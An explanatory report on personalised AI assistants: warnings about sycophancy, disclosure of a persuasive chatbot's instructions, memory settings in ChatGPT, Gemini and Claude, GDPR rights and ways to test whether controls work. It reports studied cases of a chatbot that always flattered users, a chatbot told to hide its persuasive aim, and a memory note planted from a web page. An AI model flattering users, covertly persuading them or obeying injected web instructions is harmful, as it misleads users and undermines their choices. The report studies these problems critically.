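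Warnings can also change people's opinion of an assistant more clearly than they change its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less, but remained about as convinced that they were in the right. The banner changed that conviction by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, with uncertainty ranges reaching about 0.2. This is too uncertain to establish, by the criterion the researchers set in advance, that the banner made no meaningful difference. The study does show that lower trust in a chatbot is poor evidence that it has less influence.

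Showing people a chatbot's instructions did reduce its influence in one study. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a chatbot that argued for a political position. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no label, and by 13.1 points when a prominent label said that the content was AI-generated. The shift fell to 6.3 points when a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

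Nearly everyone in all three groups already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the simple label gave them no new information. The quoted instructions did give them new information, and in advance. This may be why the instructions halved the AI's influence where general warnings had failed, although those warnings were given to people writing with AI suggestions, which differs from being argued with in a chat.

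For a personalised writing assistant, the equivalent might be a note that identifies what it added, such as "This draft promises Tom a next time, which you didn't ask for." Ana could then accept or delete that specific addition. None of these experiments tested such a note, or any warning about an assistant that imitates the user's style.

### Consent and accountability

Disclosure can be worth having even if it does not reduce the AI's influence, because it lets people decide when to accept that influence. Ana, for example, may be content for an assistant to shape her routine emails but want to write a letter of condolence without it. Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for this argument. People who saw the warnings about flattery said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again, even though the warnings did not clearly affect their judgement of the quarrel.

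This kind of consent requires information at the right time and a practical alternative. If Ana sees a notice only after reading the draft, she has already taken in its ideas. If her employer requires her to use the assistant, she has little choice even if she knows how it works.

Accountability also requires informing people other than the user. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the plain AI label had no such effect. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, which is the kind of information in the plain label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest also disclosing the purpose and instructions of persuasive systems, and note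 that regulators would have to be able to check these disclosures, since a company could misstate its aims.

A useful record for a personalised assistant would also include the source of each memory, as Cahyono recommends. If Ana found the note "does not want warnings" and saw that it came from a web page, she would know that she had never said it. The provider would then have to explain why its software had treated a stranger's instruction as her preference.

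A company could also use disclosure to shift blame, by arguing that Ana saw the warning and sent the email anyway. That argument is weak when experiments show that people seldom act on such warnings and that changing the assistant works better. But the less distorting assistant built by Röttger and colleagues was less popular, so companies have a commercial reason to prefer the warning.

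## Stored memories, default settings and opting out

Suppose Ana finds the note "does not want warnings" in her assistant's memory and wants to remove it. She could turn memory off, write her next email in a temporary chat, delete the chat that the note came from, or opt out of letting the company train its models on her data. These options are easy to confuse, but they have different effects, and opting out of training would not change her drafts.

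### What each setting does

In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, the four options work like this:

| Action | Effect on the next draft | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Turn memory off | ChatGPT stops using memories to personalise it | Past chats |
| Open a temporary chat | The user chooses beforehand whether it draws on existing memories | All earlier memories and chats |
| Delete a past chat | ChatGPT can still use a saved memory that came from the chat | The saved memory |
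| Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | None | Memories and chats, which OpenAI no longer uses to improve its models |

Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not delete saved memories, according to OpenAI. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the details ChatGPT has drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves. ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats when the user turns memory on again. Ana could therefore turn memory off in January, turn it on in March and get the same note back from the same old chat.

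To remove a fact permanently, a ChatGPT user has to delete it everywhere it appears, which can include saved memories, the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

ChatGPT also has a milder option, "Don't mention this again", which makes it refer to a piece of information less often without deleting the source. That would help if Ana were tired of reading about her sister's wedding. It's less clear whether the option would help with "does not want warnings", since a preference like that affects drafts without being mentioned in them.

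Users have to choose a temporary chat before sharing anything they do not want the assistant to remember. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *What should AI forget?* that users who realise this only afterwards can no longer use this protection. In ChatGPT, users also cannot change whether a temporary chat is personalised once it has started, and saving the chat turns it into an ordinary one that can add to the assistant's memory.

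### What the main assistants offer

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all turn memory off, remove individual items from it and hold a conversation that adds nothing to it, called an Incognito Chat in Claude. The products differ more in how much they let users see. ChatGPT has a memory summary and sometimes lists sources below an answer, such as a past chat or an email. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and the sources may not include everything that shaped the answer.

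Google began to offer a similar summary for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026) reports that it sorts Gemini's stored memories into categories such as work, relationships and preferences. Users can edit or remove details and view the history of changes. Officially, the summary is for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan, use English and have both Memory and Keep Activity turned on, although Keverenge could also open it in a browser with a free account outside the country. Because the summary requires Keep Activity, people who turn that setting off for privacy lose a tool for checking what Gemini has stored in memory.

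In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) tested the new summary by typing "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Gemini could then no longer say how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the information that Ellis had changed something about cats. If someone removed a pregnancy or an illness, the remaining trace would still reveal the subject. To remove everything, Ellis says to disable Memory, delete all chats and turn off Keep Activity.

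Email is harder to manage because the inbox holds its own copy of the information. To make Gemini forget something from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the fact again in an old chat or in the app. If Ana used this method to remove the booking confirmation for her cancelled Lisbon trip, she would also lose everything else Gemini takes from Gmail, such as flight times she wants in her drafts.

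Users can also move memories between companies. Google has help pages on downloading Gemini data and on importing data from other assistants. According to Google's *Make the switch*, the user imports data by pasting a suggested prompt into the old assistant and then pasting its reply into Gemini. Gemini receives only what the old assistant writes in that reply. When Ellis asked Gemini what it remembered, the answers were inconsistent and incomplete, so this kind of transfer could leave gaps. But Ana can delete anything she doesn't want to transfer before she pastes the reply, and being able to switch this way should make her somewhat less dependent on one provider.

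#### Defaults

9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that personalisation from past chats began rolling out to free users worldwide in February 2026. The setting was on by default when Google extended it to all users in Canada. OpenAI explains how to turn off ChatGPT's memory in a personal account, but doesn't say whether it is on by default in new accounts.

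OpenAI's newer form of memory, which continually updates a summary of the user, is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work. OpenAI also does not train models on content from business accounts by default, but it may use chats and memories from personal accounts if the training setting is on. A hospital therefore starts with more protection than a patient who discusses the same illness through a personal account. Most assistants can use at least some customer conversations to improve their models, according to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, though the rules depend on the service and the type of account.

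Google states that people who use Gemini through an employer or a school cannot delete their activity or turn it off themselves.

### What ChatGPT remembers without being asked

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what builds up in ChatGPT's memory over time. Through Prolific, they recruited 80 regular users who donated copies of their ChatGPT histories. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 users.

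ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without a request. To identify requests, Dash and colleagues searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. The search may have missed some requests. The trigger words they list are all English, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, and a message like "from now on, sign my emails with A." contains none of them. But users would have initiated most of the entries only if the search had missed more than 900 requests. The figure does not show how many entries were unwelcome, since someone who mentions being vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat it.

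OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as details of a person's health, unless the user asks. To check whether ChatGPT follows this policy, Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o two definitions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and had it label every entry. It labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. Of the participants, 54% had at least one entry in a protected category and 35% had at least one about health.

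These percentages are rough, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. The 28% also probably understates how much the law covers, since the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. A note in Ana's account that she likes short emails should qualify even though it contains no name or address.

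About half of the entries (52%) described something psychological, most often a desire or goal. One entry mentioned a user's fear of failure in career decisions. GPT-4o's labels were more reliable for this category, with 93% agreement.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories come directly from what users told ChatGPT, but they measured the share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history, which included earlier memories written by ChatGPT itself. The figure was 63% when they compared each memory with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when they used only the message that triggered it. Shared words also don't guarantee that a memory is faithful to what the user said. "Ana is Tom's client" and "Tom is Ana's client" contain the same words but mean different things.

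In a second, more direct test of meaning, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The people with memories had about 32 each, so roughly three per person were weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the apparent errors may be accurate memories, because the details came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

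Users can also limit what they reveal about themselves to ChatGPT by rephrasing their requests. Dash and colleagues trained models to suggest rewordings, such as changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the new versions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. This is useful for questions but less so for personal writing. If Ana wants help with a letter to her doctor, she has to tell the assistant that she is the patient.

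### Rights under European law

The donors in this study relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The law also lets people have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16) and, in certain circumstances, have their data erased (Article 17). They can transfer data they have given one company to another in a usable format (Article 20), and they can object to processing that a company justifies by its legitimate interests (Article 21). Google (2026) explains in its Gemini privacy hub how to object or request a correction.

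These rights apply more clearly to some memories than to others. Article 20 covers data that a person has provided, so a company could argue that it does not have to hand over an inference such as "likes Nirvana".

### What users know and what they would change

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users open their memory settings. The researchers asked whether they had known about the feature, planned to delete anything and would use it in future. They also showed the users the page for custom instructions and, at the end, offered directions for turning personalisation off. The paper is mainly about how chatbots' answers differ between accounts, and it gives no totals for these questions.

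Such totals would be hard to interpret anyway. Participants had to turn memory on for the study, and those who asked how to turn it off again did not necessarily want it off. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey or its Gemini version, only 800 finished, and some of the others were reluctant to create or log into an account. The people most worried about privacy may therefore have been the most likely to drop out.

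For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) asked 20 people at an American university to build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts and then look through their stored memories. Fifteen knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one chat to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Awareness among ordinary users is probably lower, because everyone in this group had used ChatGPT for at least a year and most had some programming experience.

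Fourteen of the 20 participants had ChatGPT memories to review. They mostly found the memories accurate, though some were out of date or came from a single conversation that had meant little to the participant. One participant found a stored date of birth and decided to delete it. Another was happy to let the company collect information in return for personalisation. A third thought that personalisation helped with structure but was "not super useful for writing in a way that feels like me".

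#### Separate memories for separate contexts

Several participants in that study wanted ChatGPT to remember a software project but not their personal lives. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) explored this wish in more depth in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, through interviews with 12 disabled adults. Seven welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or bodily needs, because it saved them from explaining themselves repeatedly. For someone who types slowly, this can improve access as well as convenience.

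But assistants also used the same information where it did not belong. An assistant told one participant to have caregivers loosen the cap on a water bottle, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat the clients' organisations as that person's employers. Diet rules from a participant's separate nutrition persona reappeared when the participant asked about dinner with a friend. Taheri has seen this in writing too, when an assistant inserted a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

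The participant with the water bottle kept separate accounts for business, private life and a hobby. This person explained that it was easier to correct an assistant that knew too little than to untangle contexts it had mixed up. Ana might do the same with one account for clients and another for friends, but she would have to teach both how she writes.

Taheri and colleagues also asked about a button on each message that would tell the assistant whether to remember it. Eight participants discussed the button, and four rejected it. One objected that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant. Ana's wedding trip is irrelevant to an invoice but useful in an email to Tom, and she may not be thinking of either when she first mentions the trip. Five participants discussed being able to see what an assistant stores or where a remembered detail came from, and all five liked the idea.

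Xu and colleagues tried a different approach, in which users set standing rules. They collected 179 cases in which people had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some of these, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, fall outside the usual lists of sensitive data. They then built FENCE, a system in which users choose once which categories the rules cover. When a conversation touches on one of those categories, the assistant can use the information for the current task but does not add anything from that conversation to its memory. Users can make exceptions.

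Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories afterwards, and found FENCE more usable and trustworthy. All of them had previously wanted an AI to forget something, so they had more reason than most people to value such rules. Their ratings also measure how much control they felt they had, and people can trust a rule even when it fails to detect a sensitive conversation.

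### How to test whether a setting works

Ellis's question about cats had one right answer, so a single attempt was informative, but drafts vary from one attempt to the next even when nothing has changed. Suppose Ana's assistant mentions Lisbon in 70% of emails that turn Tom down, whether memory is on or off. If she writes one email with each setting, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that only the one written with memory on will mention Lisbon, and she will wrongly conclude that the switch works.

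A proper test repeats the same request under each setting. Ana has a saved note about Lisbon and a booking confirmation in Gmail. Researchers could generate 40 drafts per setting in random order, each in a new chat, and have someone who does not know the setting count how many mention Lisbon. The results might look like this:

| Setting (invented results) | Drafts that mention Lisbon, out of 40 |
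|---|---|
| Memory on, Gmail connected | 28 |
| The same again, as a check | 26 |
| Saved note deleted | 25 |
| Note and related chats deleted, Gmail disconnected | 1 |
| All personalisation off | 0 |

The second row shows how much the count can change by chance. Deleting the note lowered it by three, from 70% of drafts to 62.5%. With n drafts per setting, the standard error of a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is:

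√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

This gives a standard error of about 10.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 13. The test has not shown that deleting the note has an effect. Forty drafts per setting give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, but the same chance of detecting a fall of only 7.5 points would require more than 600 drafts per setting.

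Deleting the other copies clearly has an effect. An assistant with no information about Ana would be unlikely to guess Lisbon, so the one remaining mention means that a copy has probably survived somewhere. The zero in the last row is reassuring but not conclusive. If the true rate were 7%, a run of 40 drafts would contain no mention about one time in 20.

Style needs a different measure, since no single word reveals it. A program can score how different two drafts are, for example with the cosine distance. Let d(on, off) be the average distance between drafts written with personalisation and drafts written without it, and let d(on, on) and d(off, off) be the average distances between different drafts under the same setting. The effect of the setting is then:

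D = d(on, off) − ½[d(on, on) + d(off, off)]

If the three averages are 0.18, 0.12 and 0.14, D is 0.18 − 0.13 = 0.05. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle the labels "on" and "off" among the drafts thousands of times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than one shuffle in 20 gives a value as high as 0.05, the setting probably changes the drafts. The researchers would still need samples of Ana's own writing to find out whether the setting makes the drafts more like hers.

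Testing can contaminate the memory, because 40 requests about Thursday leave behind 40 chats on that subject. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this because they can use existing memories without creating new ones. However, they would not test the main memory switch. For that, researchers would have to use ordinary chats and delete what each chat leaves behind. They should also wait after each deletion before testing again, and check that each chat is new. Wang and colleagues told participants to start a new chat for every question, but 4 of the 32 usable chat links they inspected contained earlier conversation.

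Existing studies come close to this test but don't fully carry it out. Wang and colleagues compared the company recommendations the same models gave with and without personal accounts. Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers when they sent the question repeatedly through a developer interface with no memory, but in only 35% when people asked in their own accounts. The accounts clearly made a difference, but the consumer apps may differ from the developer interface in ways other than memory, and nobody turned memory off in the same account to compare.

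Entezami and Endres isolated the cause better in a separate experiment. They had two models build 800 websites in new chats without memory, ten for each combination of model, task and invented user. Only the user's name and age changed between users. For personal websites, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 100 lines of styling code for young users and 77 for older ones. Because these details were in the request, the experiment shows that personal information can change the output, but not whether deleting it from memory would reverse the change. None of the 20 people who built their own sites mentioned design or code as something ChatGPT had personalised, which suggests that users could easily fail to notice whether a setting is working.

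#### Controls that only reassure

A placebo control is a setting that makes users feel in control without changing the output. Ana would have one if she deleted the Lisbon note and saw it disappear from the list, but kept getting much the same drafts. This can happen without the company intending it, because the assistant can still use a second copy in her inbox.

Researchers could test how far such settings reassure people by giving one group a memory switch that works, a second group a switch that does nothing and a third group no switch, then telling everyone the truth afterwards. If the first two groups reported equal control, their answers would not be evidence that the switch works. This is plausible, since people in the postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues reported some control even over texts they could not change.

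### What a low opt-out rate means

Suppose a company announces that only 6% of its users have turned memory off. It might argue that the other 94% agree to it. The same rate can arise in two very different groups of users:

| Invented example | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Users who would object if they understood memory | 6% | 40% |
| Objectors who know that the feature exists | 100% | 60% |
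| Of those, the share who find the setting and use it | 100% | 25% |
| Opt-out rate | 6% | 6% |

In the second group, more than a third of all users would object but have done nothing. The 60% matches the share of Entezami and Endres's participants who were familiar with features such as Memory. One of Taheri and colleagues' interviewees learned only during the interview that assistants remember anything.

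Some people leave memory on even though they dislike part of what it does. For example, a user may want the assistant to remember details about her clients but not about her health. Turning memory off would stop it from using either. If she deletes the health note instead, the opt-out rate won't reflect her objection.

Still, a low rate is not evidence that users haven't agreed. The first group in the table has considered the matter, and nearly everyone in it approves. Some real users are like this, including the participant who was happy to trade information for personalisation and the disabled users who were glad not to repeat themselves. If someone knows about the setting, could easily change it and likes the results, leaving it alone can be a choice.

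Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, and under its recitals, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A setting that is on by default therefore cannot establish legal consent on its own. The processing may still be legal, because the GDPR also allows companies to rely on other grounds, such as legitimate interests.

A company could learn more by randomly assigning new users to start with memory on or off. If most people in both groups kept the setting they were given, the opt-out rate would mainly reflect the default. None of the studies above varied the default. To learn what people prefer, the company would have to ask everyone to choose, with neither option preselected, because people who never touch their settings express no preference under either default. It could ask again after a month, showing each person their stored memories and two versions of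 the same email, one written with those memories and one without.
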